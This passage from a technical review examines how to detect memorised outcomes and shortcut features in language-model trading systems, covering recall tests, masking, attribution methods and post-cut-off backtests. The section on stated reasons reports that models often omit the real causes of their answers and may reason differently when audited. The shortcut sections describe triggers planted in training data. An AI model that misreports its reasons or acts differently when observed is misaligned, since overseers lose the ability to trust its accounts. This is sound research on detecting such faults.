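Here $\mu(X)$ is the return that the text genuinely implies, $\varepsilon$ is the part of the return that nobody could have foreseen, $L$ is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and $\gamma$ is how far it uses that memory in its forecast. The researchers use lookahead propensity as the measure of $L$. When they regress returns on forecasts with the same $L$, the slope is

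$$\beta(L) = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma L\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma^2 L^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

If the model does not use its memory, $\gamma$ is zero and the slope is 1 at every level of recall, so $\delta$ is zero. If $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, the slope is above 1 wherever the model remembers something.

Several assumptions must hold, given the regression's controls, for a positive $\delta$ to show that the model uses its memory. Lookahead propensity must be unrelated to the genuine content of the news and to the unforeseeable part of the return. The unforeseeable part must also average zero whatever the news implied and be equally volatile at all levels of propensity. For contamination to produce a positive $\delta$, the model must use its memory only partially, and the slope must not fall as propensity rises.

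The last condition can fail when contamination is heavy. Suppose the text explains 1% of the variance of returns and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The slope rises from 1 to 5.5 as $L$ increases to 0.18, then falls to about 2 when $L$ reaches 1. If every company-day in the sample had an $L$ above 0.18, the estimated $\delta$ would be negative even though the model used its memory throughout. A positive $\delta$ is therefore evidence of contamination, but a zero or negative $\delta$ does not rule it out. The test also does not estimate $\gamma$.

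The assumption of equal volatility is doubtful too. Average lookahead propensity peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when share prices swung wildly. If a model with no memory gets the direction right 55% of the time, following its forecasts earns an average of 0.1% on days when shares move by 1%, and 0.3% on days when they move by 3%. Its forecasts would look stronger in the volatile periods that the press covered most, when propensity is also high. Dividing each return by the share's recent volatility would reduce this problem.

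Gao and colleagues respond to such worries with a placebo test on 2024, when the model could not have memorised anything. The headline forecasts still predicted returns, but $\delta$ was no longer significant (t-statistic 1.06). They argue that if lookahead propensity merely picked out famous companies, its effect should have persisted at least partly. But propensity varied by only a few millionths in 2024 and may no longer have separated famous companies from obscure ones. A stricter test would be to rank companies by their average propensity before the cut-off and check whether forecasts for the top half still worked better in 2024.

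The investment data give another reason for caution. The tiny differences between $P_{up}$ and $P_{down}$ after the cut-off predicted investment with a t-statistic of 2.98, although the model could not have remembered those quarters. The model was probably drawing on general knowledge of which companies invest heavily. The earlier regression removed each company's average, but the later one covered only three quarters, so it could adjust only for broad industry.

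### Removing the names

Researchers can also try to prevent recall by masking the company's identity. Glasserman and Lin (2023) compared trading on original headlines with trading on headlines from which they had removed the company's name. Over the period covered by the model's training data, trading on the anonymised headlines did better. If memory had been the main influence, it should have done worse. Glasserman and Lin attribute the result to distraction, meaning that the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of a particular headline. For example, a model that associates a company with years of success may play down bad news about it.

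Masking a company's name removes some of the model's recall, which should lower the backtest result, and removes distraction, which should raise it. It also removes information that an investor legitimately had, such as the company's industry. Equal results with and without names could therefore mean that memory plays no part, or that these effects cancel out.

Later methods remove more information. *Entity Neutering* (Engelberg, Manela and colleagues, 2025) strips out details such as company names and dates. In the BlindTrade framework, several language-model agents build a portfolio from anonymised tickers. Roy and colleagues class the loss of information as high for both. They also cite *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studied earnings-call transcripts and found that losing information can do more harm than the bias that anonymisation was meant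 to prevent.

Masking may also fail to stop recall, because a transcript with the name removed may still mention a product, an acquisition or an unusual sales figure. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that neither masking nor instructions to respect a historical boundary prevented recall. A useful check, described in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, is to measure how often the model can still identify the company from the masked input.

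*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) compared masking with other remedies. Eleven open models traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500 from 2010 to 2020, first with the fund's ticker visible and then with a placeholder instead. Masking raised the Sharpe ratio for seven models and lowered it for four. A stricter instruction not to use later knowledge also raised it for seven and lowered it for four.

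This masking was weak because the prompt still contained the date and the latest closing price. For an index fund, the date alone may be enough to identify the outcome, since the model's training data may show that US shares kept rising for years after, say, March 2013. The experiment is therefore better evidence against replacing only names than against removing every identifying detail.

### Changing the facts

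If a model recites a remembered outcome, its forecast should stay the same when the evidence changes. *Profit Mirage* tests this on five trading agents built on GPT-4o, using ten well-known technology and consumer companies and 30 important dates for each between January 2022 and June 2023. The researchers removed or rewrote events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered technical indicators and valuation ratios.

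Between 69% and 82% of the forecasts did not change. The paper attributes this to memory, but an agent that remembers nothing could produce the same figures. For example, if an agent ignored its inputs and recommended buying 80% of the time, holding 10% and selling 10%, two independent recommendations would agree 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66% of the time. Some of the alterations may also have been too small to justify a different forecast.

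Running the same alterations on dates after the training cut-off would help distinguish memory from a bias towards famous technology companies. An agent that had relied on remembered outcomes should respond more to its inputs on those dates, whereas one that is merely biased should respond as little as before.

Reversing a single fact would also make the results easier to interpret than altering many at once. If researchers change a report of record profits to one of record losses and the agent still recommends buying, they know the recommendation should have moved toward selling.

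### Detecting text the model has seen

Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities. A common variant, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of only the least likely fifth of the words or word fragments, because memorised text should contain few that the model rates as very unlikely.

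Roy and colleagues tried to use such scores to remove contaminated trading signals. They ran 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies through seven open models, covering 2019 to mid-2024. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 and a 49% improvement from filtering. In the second version, Roy and colleagues withdrew those claims after finding three errors:

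- They had subtracted trading costs from the competing strategies but not from their own.
- The evaluation dates were about 21 days apart, but the calculation treated them as consecutive, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5.
- For 56.7% of the combinations of share and date, the filter removed nothing.

After the corrections, no filter had better risk-adjusted performance than the unfiltered average of the models. Dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter. The study had 277 evaluation dates and would have needed about 862 to detect a benefit of the size observed, so a small gain from filtering remains possible.

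The scores had a more basic problem. Three of the models were versions of GPT-2 with a cut-off in October 2019, and the other four had cut-offs in 2023 or 2024. For any day in 2021, only the newer four could have had the outcome in their training data. So a score that differs between GPT-2 and newer models for unrelated reasons will seem to detect memory.

Roy and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a model whose training included the date above one whose training did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The raw scores had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.99, but adjusting for each model's usual level reduced the range to between 0.487 and 0.537. A feature based on the distance to the training cut-off had an AUC of 1.000, but only because the researchers had used the cut-off to define which dates counted as training dates.

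Membership inference may still be useful for some models. The largest model tested here had 7 billion parameters, and small models may have memorised little about individual days. A model may also not have read the relevant text, even if the date is before its cut-off. But anyone who proposes a membership inference score should show that it works within a single model, especially on dates just before and just after the cut-off. The one model that seemed to pass overall had an AUC of 0.93, which dropped to 0.38 on dates close to the cut-off.

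### Subtracting what the model remembers

Other researchers try to correct the forecast while the model is producing it. Li, Wang and Ma call their method FinCAD. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a numerical score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. FinCAD calculates these scores twice, once with the financial data in the prompt and once with only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out memories. It then combines them:

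$$\text{corrected} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{score}_{data} - \alpha\,\text{score}_{memory}$$

Suppose "buy" scores 2 points higher than "sell" when the model sees the data, which gives "buy" a probability of 88% if those are the only options. From memory alone, "buy" scores 3 points higher. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected difference is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, and the probability of buying falls to 73%. If the memory prompt had favoured neither action, the correction would have been unnecessary and would have made the model overconfident, raising the difference to 4 and the probability to 98%.

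To limit this, FinCAD sets $\alpha$ separately for each company and date. It prompts the model to say how the share moved after the date and measures how strongly the model favours "up" or "down". The correction is large when the model is more confident than usual for that company and when its confidence varies a lot between dates. Steady confidence suggests a general tendency to favour one answer for that company, which the method does not correct.

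In the main experiment, five models each traded stock in five large US companies from 2010 to 2020. On average, the correction lowered total returns by 19.1% for Phi-4-14B, 45.4% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 67.1% for Starling-7B, the largest drop. Llama-3.1-8B's average return rose by 26.5%, mainly because of Apple.

In 2025, after the reported cut-offs, the method changed the results little, but only for the three larger models. Starling-7B, which had the largest correction, did worse than its uncorrected version on four of its five shares that year. For Phi-4-14B, the corrected and uncorrected results were identical because $\alpha$ was zero every day. This shows that the correction switched off when it should have, but not whether the earlier corrections removed only memory.

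A fall in returns is also hard to interpret for these shares. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, what $100,000 became between 2010 and 2020.

| Share | Buy and hold | Qwen2.5-14B, uncorrected | Qwen2.5-14B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

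The uncorrected model earned less than buy and hold on all five shares, so any memory it had did not help it time its trades. It may have bought the shares because it remembered that these companies did well. But all five rose enormously, and the agents could not sell short, so anything that made an agent invest less would have lowered its return. A useful control would subtract the scores produced by an irrelevant prompt, at the same strength, and check whether returns fell by a similar amount.

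Results for smaller companies are inconsistent as well. In the main comparison, the correction to Qwen2.5-14B's returns shrinks from 45.4% for the giant companies to 26.7% for the one medium-sized company and 0.9% for the one small company, as would be expected if the model remembered less about smaller companies. But across all six smaller companies in the appendix, the correction raised the model's returns by an average of 6.1%.

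Li, Wang and Ma also tested whether the correction makes a backtest better at ranking models. For the eleven models that traded the S&P 500 fund, it raised the rank correlation between their Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020 and in 2025 from 0.80 to 0.87. The improvement depended on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and disappeared when the researchers left it out. The correction moved that model from second place in the backtest to fifth, closer to its seventh place in 2025, while the ranks of the other ten moved slightly further from their 2025 order overall.

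Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small helper models instead of a memory prompt. They train one on the information to forget and the other on information to keep, and adjust the large model's scores by the difference:

$$\text{corrected} = \text{score}_{large} + \alpha\,(\text{score}_{keep} - \text{score}_{forget})$$

The method lowers the probability of any word that is much more likely under the "forget" model. With a main model of 27 billion parameters and two helpers of 4 billion each, the method adds about 30% to the computation per word. FinCAD roughly doubles the computation because it runs the main model twice.

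In one experiment, the main model, Google's Gemma 3, had memorised a set of company takeovers. The correction significantly reduced its recall of the chosen deals while barely lowering its score on a general knowledge test. In another, Merchant and Levy asked Gemma to pick airline shares. They made it forget reports from 2014 to 2016 and keep those from 2022 to 2024, which reduced its bias towards airlines whose fortunes had since changed.

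Neither experiment measured trading profits. The airline example removed old knowledge, but a backtest requires removing knowledge of events after the decision date. A backtest over many years would also require different "forget" data as that date moved forward. Merchant and Levy warn that the method can become unstable if the small models use a different answer format from the large one.

### What each test needs, and where they disagree

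The table compares the tests by the access they require and by other causes of a result that looks like memory.

| Test | Access required | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | Text answers | Lucky guesses or general knowledge |
| Lookahead propensity | Probabilities of the answer words | Larger price moves on well-covered days |
| Masking | Text answers | Loss of legitimate information |
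| Altered inputs | Text answers | A fixed preference for certain shares |
| Membership inference | Probabilities of every word in the prompt | Differences between models |
| FinCAD | Full scores at every step | Less money invested in rising shares |
| Helper models | Full scores, plus two smaller models | Loss of other knowledge |

Researchers can run the last three on open models, but many commercial services do not provide enough information. For services that return only text, *HindsightBench* (2026) proposes estimating lookahead propensity by asking the same question many times. This method can easily miss small probabilities. If the model has a 5% chance of giving a direction each time, 20 repetitions will all return "unknown" 36% of the time.

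Comparing a model's results before and after its training cut-off also requires knowing the true cut-off date. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its vendor reports. *FinCutBench* (2026) provides a bank of financial questions for each month, which researchers can use to locate the cut-off. If they place it too late, they count months the model has never seen among the months it remembers, and the difference between the two periods looks smaller than it is.

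Recall tests consistently show that large models remember many market outcomes, but the evidence is much less consistent on whether this improves forecasts. Gao and colleagues found stronger forecasts where recall was high, while Glasserman and Lin found that a model's familiarity with a company could make its forecasts worse. HindsightBench concludes that contamination raises accuracy in some models and not in others, so a detector calibrated on one model may give misleading results on another. Roy and colleagues cite a comparison in which models trained only on text from before each date achieved Sharpe ratios similar to a much larger conventional model's, which suggests a modest bias in forecasts from financial news.

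Most of these tests check for memories of particular dates and can miss vaguer hindsight. A model may answer "unknown" when asked for NVIDIA's share price on a day in May 2012 but still have learned that the company became hugely successful. The regression used by Gao and colleagues removes each company's average return, and FinCAD deliberately keeps steady opinions such as "NVIDIA is a strong company", treating them as legitimate reasoning. In a backtest that starts in 2010, that opinion may come largely from what happened afterwards, and buying NVIDIA because of it would have been extremely profitable.

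## Looking inside the model for the features it uses

Researchers can change a model's inputs or examine its internal calculations to look for the features it relies on. Some of these methods work on any investment model, while others work only on neural networks whose internal values are accessible.

### Shuffling, removing and isolating a feature

The simplest method, permutation importance, has three steps:

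1. Measure the trained model's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Shuffle one feature across the rows, so that each month gets another month's value, and leave the other features alone.
3. Measure accuracy again without retraining, and average over several shuffles.

In the two-feature example, the best classifier always follows the shortcut, even when the genuine feature predicts a different outcome. Shuffling the shortcut lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, while shuffling the genuine feature does not change it.

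Shuffling identifies the feature the model uses, but cannot show whether that feature will stay predictive. If the feature with 60% accuracy in training had been the one that stayed predictive, shuffling would have given the same numbers. The difference appears only in data from after the shift, where the classifier is right 45% of the time and shuffling the shortcut raises its accuracy to 50%.

Removing a feature and retraining measures how much the model's accuracy depends on having that feature available. Without the shortcut, the classifier learns the genuine feature and scores 55%, so accuracy falls by 5 points instead of 10.

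A researcher can also train a small model on the suspect feature alone. If industry labels alone produce nearly the same forecasts as a model with 900 inputs, the large model may be doing little more than recognising industries. In the example, a model trained only on the shortcut makes the same forecast as the full classifier every month, while a model trained only on the genuine feature agrees with it in 51% of months. Matching forecasts are better evidence than matching accuracy, because two models can be equally accurate but right in different months. But the large model might still use some other feature that moves with the suspect one. The same problem arises when a researcher uses a simple trading strategy to imitate the model.

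### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model with a set $N$ of $M$ features, let $v(S)$ be the average forecast when only the features in $S$ have their actual values and background data supply the rest. Feature $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

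The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the forecast when feature $i$ is added. The values for all features add up to the difference between this forecast and the average forecast. SHAP, the most widely used family of methods for computing these values, usually estimates them from a sample of orders or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

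In a month when both features in the example point up, the shortcut adds 0.41 to the classifier's log-odds and the genuine feature adds 0.20. The genuine feature gets about a third of the credit even though it never changes the predicted direction. That credit is misleading if the investor trades only on direction, but the genuine feature does affect profit if the size of the trade depends on the score.

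In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026), Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu traced each feature's effect from portfolio weights through turnover and returns to the Sharpe ratio after costs. Some features had little influence on the weights but caused so much trading that they reduced net performance. The researchers then used past attributions to raise or lower each feature's influence without retraining. Over 2006 to 2024, the best version raised a neural network's net Sharpe ratio from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly by cutting average daily turnover from 26.7% to 13.0%. Only about 10% of the yearly attributions to the Sharpe ratio were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%, so a single year's attributions are weak evidence of which features made money.

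### How correlated predictors hide importance

Suppose the data contain three identical copies of the shortcut under different names, and a model follows the majority of the three. Shuffling any one copy changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority. Each copy therefore appears unimportant when tested alone, but shuffling all three at once lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%.

Shapley values spread the credit for a shortcut across duplicate inputs. If a model splits the shortcut's weight of 0.41 evenly among three copies, each contributes about 0.14. The genuine feature, at 0.20, then ranks first, although the copies together still decide every forecast. Stock models are prone to this because they have many near-duplicate inputs.

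Shuffling also creates impossible rows, such as a share with both a high price-earnings ratio and a high earnings yield. Common versions of SHAP have the same weakness because they fill in missing features as if all features were independent, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this can produce misleading explanations. Conditional versions fill in only values that fit the known features, but they can credit a feature the model ignores. If a model uses only one of two identical features, a conditional version gives each half the credit. A safer approach is to group related features and shuffle or attribute each group as a whole.

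### Attribution in trading research

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used attribution to expose a shortcut in a trading model. The closest is *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), which checks SHAP results for two warning signs: a single proxy that dominates the forecasts, and a feature whose effect changes sign between folds. It reports that the same few features were influential across assets and that their effects agreed with theory. A shortcut that worked throughout the sample could pass both checks. Caron, Müller and Kriebel used stricter data splits to look for shortcuts in credit models.

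Researchers more often use attribution to argue that a model is sound. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) treats systematic patterns in Shapley values as preliminary evidence that a network has found stable structure in prices and trades. One such pattern is short-term reversal, where past rises lower the forecast. But the shortcut in the two-feature example also produces a perfectly systematic pattern, and bid-ask bounce can produce reversals that nobody can trade on.

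Comparing attributions over time helps only if the method uses actual returns. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes methods with and without them. Explanation shift compares past and current attributions of the forecasts. Like any method based on inputs alone, it misses a concept shift. In the two-feature example, the shortcut still contributes 0.41 after it has stopped working. The other method attributes the model's errors to features, so it can show which feature is now making the forecasts worse.

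### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the method finds it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a mark (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the mark to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every mark and class.

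They tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps highlight influential pixels, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The third method, TCAV, builds on a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal values:

1. Collect examples with and without a concept, such as the tag, and record the network's internal values for each.
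2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights give a direction that represents the concept.
3. Check how often a small move in that direction raises the network's score for a class.

Without the third step, a probe shows only that the information is present in the network. For example, a network that forecasts returns may encode a company's industry without using it to make the forecast.

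Testers could use attribution maps and TCAV to confirm a visible tag or stripe they already suspected, but had difficulty confirming the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it. In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, users not warned | Faulty model, users warned | Sound model, users not warned |
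|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made users who hadn't been warned about a possible shortcut more doubtful, but their median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Only users who knew about the possible shortcut and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to explanation methods, suggesting that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

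Newer methods search for candidates automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start by having a language model read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns as short computer tests, such as "contains the word *never*". Their procedure then has three steps:

1. Keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
2. Keep those that seem to sway the classifier even when the correct label is a different one.
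3. Edit the pattern out of individual texts, preserving the meaning, and check whether the probability of the associated label falls.

On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the procedure confirmed that the classifier BERT used 9 of 10 candidate patterns and that a related model, RoBERTa, used 6. On a sentiment task, it found none that the model used. The procedure is a clear advance on asking people to spot a shortcut in a picture. However, the main patterns it found in the sentence task were already well known, and the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text that described them.

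*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports similar success with sounds. Its method clearly identified three of the four planted shortcuts that models had learned, described the fourth too vaguely, and raised no false alarms. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a tool that clusters attribution maps to find groups of images a model treats differently, but the tool performed poorly with complex features and when very few examples contradicted the shortcut. Investors usually face both conditions, since a shortcut that worked for a decade will have failed in few months.

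### Shortcuts in the wording of a text

Models that trade on news can pick up shortcuts far subtler than a tag on an X-ray. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a benchmark with seven types, including single words, writing styles and the topics a review mentions. In one version, the word "honestly" appears in every five-star review, in none of the one-star reviews, and at rates in between for the other ratings. A second test set reverses the pattern. These are some of the results for BERT:

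| Planted shortcut | Task | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | Yelp ratings | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Mention of a country or a city | Yelp ratings | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | Yelp ratings | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| The word "honestly" | Four emotions | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Opinion of a beer's aroma | Rating of its feel in the mouth | 91.2% | 69.5% |

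In the emotion task, the model scored below 25% on the reversed set, worse than random guessing. The country and city result is especially relevant to news models because the test used places that did not appear in training. The model had learned the category, so masking particular names in a prompt might not remove such a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not reliably more robust. Methods designed to resist shortcuts sometimes did better than these models, but none handled all seven types of shortcut.

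### Attention heads that settle on a label early

Finding the part of a network that processes a shortcut can show how the shortcut affects the answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using a "good" actor for positive reviews and a "bad" actor for negative ones. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when the test text contained the bad actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when it contained the good one.

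They located the cause with path patching, which involves running the model three times:

1. Run the model on a review that contains the shortcut name.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same length, and save the internal values.
3. Run the original review again, but replace one component's output with the saved value. If the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative" changes a lot, that component helps carry the shortcut.

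A few attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, affected the answer most directly. They took information favouring one label from the position of a name and added it to the final answer. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so this information could not depend on the part of the review that came after the name.

Restoring this pathway in reviews with a neutral name reproduced a little over half of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and about two thirds of it on negative ones. With the heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed. But accuracy on negative reviews with the "good" actor was still 11 points lower than on the originals.

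Eshuijs and colleagues warn that other shortcuts may work differently and that later attention heads can compensate for those switched off. Someone with access to an open news model could run the same test by replacing "Tesla" with an unfamiliar company name. This would show whether the name directly changes the forecast, but some of that effect may come from legitimate knowledge of the company's business.

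### Splitting a language model's state into concepts

A single internal value in a language model usually takes part in representing many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates these values into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which proposes uses in trading and bias detection, gives the training objective. If $x$ is the model's internal state, $h$ the list of features and $x'$ the state rebuilt from them, training minimises

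$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term keeps the information, and the second pushes most features to zero, so each feature may come to represent a single concept.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, applied this to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features. They defined 46 economic topics, such as inflation and leverage, and had a language model write sample texts for each. They kept the 7,278 features that responded strongly and selectively to one of the topics. To measure what drove a forecast, they asked whether a news article would raise or lower some economic variable, and calculated

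$$c_j = \sum_s z_{js}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p(\text{increase})}{p(\text{decrease})}$$

where $z_{js}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at position $s$ in the text. A feature counts only if it is active and the answer is sensitive to it.

The results were mostly sensible. Corporate finance topics made up 61% of the total contribution to forecasts of business investment, while bond forecasts drew most on financial markets, especially fixed income. For the 2008 crisis, the model wrongly predicted that the interest rate on Treasury bills would rise, because investors would flee to safety. Such a flight raises the price of the bills and lowers their rate. The researchers reversed the forecast by strengthening a feature linked to quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds, but they chose that feature knowing how central banks had responded.

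In a trading test by Chen and colleagues on company news from 2015 to 2024, weakening a feature for positive sentiment reduced the share of news classed as good from 67.6% to 58.4% and raised the Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. Changing a feature gives stronger evidence that the model uses it than a probe does. However, much of the news may be in the model's training data, and the comparison is fair only if weakening the feature doesn't affect the model's recall of that news, which the researchers assume.

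This approach can easily miss an unexpected shortcut. The researchers thought of the 46 topics beforehand, and the selection drops 94% of the features. A feature that responds to a company's name, a date or the style of a press release would probably be among those dropped. To look for shortcuts, a tester should rank all 131,072 features by their contribution to the forecast and read the texts that activate the top ones.

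### A model's stated reasons for a trade

A language-model agent can give a plausible reason for every trade. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible reason is not evidence of what caused the decision. Studies that compare stated reasons with measured influence find partial agreement at best, though none of the studies described here tests the reasons given for actual trades.

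Chen and colleagues asked Gemma to weight the 46 topics by their importance to each forecast, and compared the average weights with the topics' internal contributions. For 4 of 14 economic variables, including the Treasury-bill rate, the correlation was not statistically significant. Even where the averages correlate strongly, the weights and contributions could differ on individual articles.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four open models on predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of finance professionals' licences. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared the answer with the model's SHAP values. When the models also had to give a rationale, the best model's answers agreed with its SHAP values for 57.2% of features and the worst's for 29.4%, compared with 33%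 for guessing. The researchers suspect that the answers follow the ordinary meaning of feature names such as "profit". The SHAP values were rough because they came from only four random feature orders per case, though even this took about 440 model calls for each loan. The models were also asked about each feature's effect in general, so a wrong answer does not show that a model would give the wrong reason for a particular decision.

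*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared models' predictions and stated rules with the true pattern in 20 artificial tasks. The predictions largely matched the pattern in ten tasks, but in four of those the stated rule did not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises more direct evidence from experiments in which hints planted in the prompt clearly changed models' answers but were often missing from their written reasoning. A trading agent could likewise base a decision on a company's name but cite its earnings as the reason.

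*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that explanations help an observer predict what a model will do in related cases. About 15% of explanations from small models led every observer model to the wrong prediction, compared with about 7% for leading models. A model's explanations can therefore be informative on average and still omit a shortcut.

Asking a language model to explain its choice can also change that choice, as *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found for choices between risky options. The reason an agent gives during an audit may therefore be for a different decision from the one it makes when nobody asks for a reason.

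*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests explanations by checking whether the concepts that most affect an answer are the ones the explanation mentions. For a trading agent, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Record the agent's decision many times without asking for a reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on single runs, and notes that even removing a comma can change an answer.
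2. Ask for the reason in separate runs, and check that the decisions stay the same.
3. Change the fact that the agent cites, such as an earnings figure, and see how often the decision changes.
4. Do the same with facts it does not cite, including the company's name and industry.

If the agent says it bought a share because of the company's earnings, but the edits show that its decision follows the company's name and ignores the earnings, the stated reason is false. If the agent says it bought the share because the company is in technology, and the edits confirm this, the reason is true, but the rule may still be a shortcut.

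## Performance after the training cut-off and in live markets

A model cannot have memorised returns from after it was finished. Researchers can test it on such returns by running it on market data from after its training cut-off, or by freezing a trading strategy and waiting for new returns. The first method is faster, but whoever writes the agent's prompts and trading rules may already know what the market did in that period. Freezing the strategy avoids this problem, but a clear answer can take many years.

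### The same agents before and after the cut-off

In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues also ran their five GPT-4o agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents) on Nasdaq-100 shares before and after the model's training cut-off of October 2023. They compared the second and third quarters of 2021 with the second half of 2024 because the market rose by similar amounts in both periods, 13.79% and 13.35%. After the cut-off, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

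*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared almost the same two periods. It used AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program in which several language-model agents analyse shares and another sets the portfolio, to trade Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla once a month. Buying and holding the five shares returned 25.3% in the 2021 period and 24.8% in the 2024 period. The table shows each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return for the same period, in percentage points. Benhenda calls this difference alpha, although the calculation does not adjust for factors.

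| Strategy | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |
| Buy the recent winners | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
| Buy the recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
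| Random weights | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |

The three conventional models lost more than 15 points each, while the results of the two Pitinf models, which their vendor designed to exclude information from after January 2020, hardly changed. But results also moved by as much as 10 points in either direction for the simple rules in the last four rows, which cannot memorise anything. The part of Llama 3.1 70B's drop that memory could explain is about 13 points when measured against the rule that buys recent winners, but only 4.5 points against the rule that buys recent losers. Each period contains just six monthly decisions about five shares, so much of the variation may be due to luck.

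DeepSeek's drop is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Benhenda puts the model's training cut-off at July 2024, but *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about July 2025. If the later date is right, the training data covered both periods, so the drop cannot be explained by the second period's outcomes being missing from that data.

The before-and-after comparison in *Profit Mirage* covers only language-model agents, with no memory-free strategies as a baseline. The agents' developers may also have tuned their designs on data from before 2024, which would lower later returns even if GPT-4o remembered nothing. Li and colleagues also had some interest in finding a large drop, because they present their own trading system as the remedy.

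A better design would test two models with different cut-offs on the same dates. Suppose model A has a cut-off in 2023, model B has one in 2021, and both trade in 2022 and 2024 market data. Only A's training data could cover 2022, and neither model's could cover 2024. If A beats B by 12 points in 2022 and by 3 points in 2024, the estimated effect of memory is 12 − 3 = 9 points. The subtraction removes shared effects of market differences between the years and any constant difference in ability between the models.

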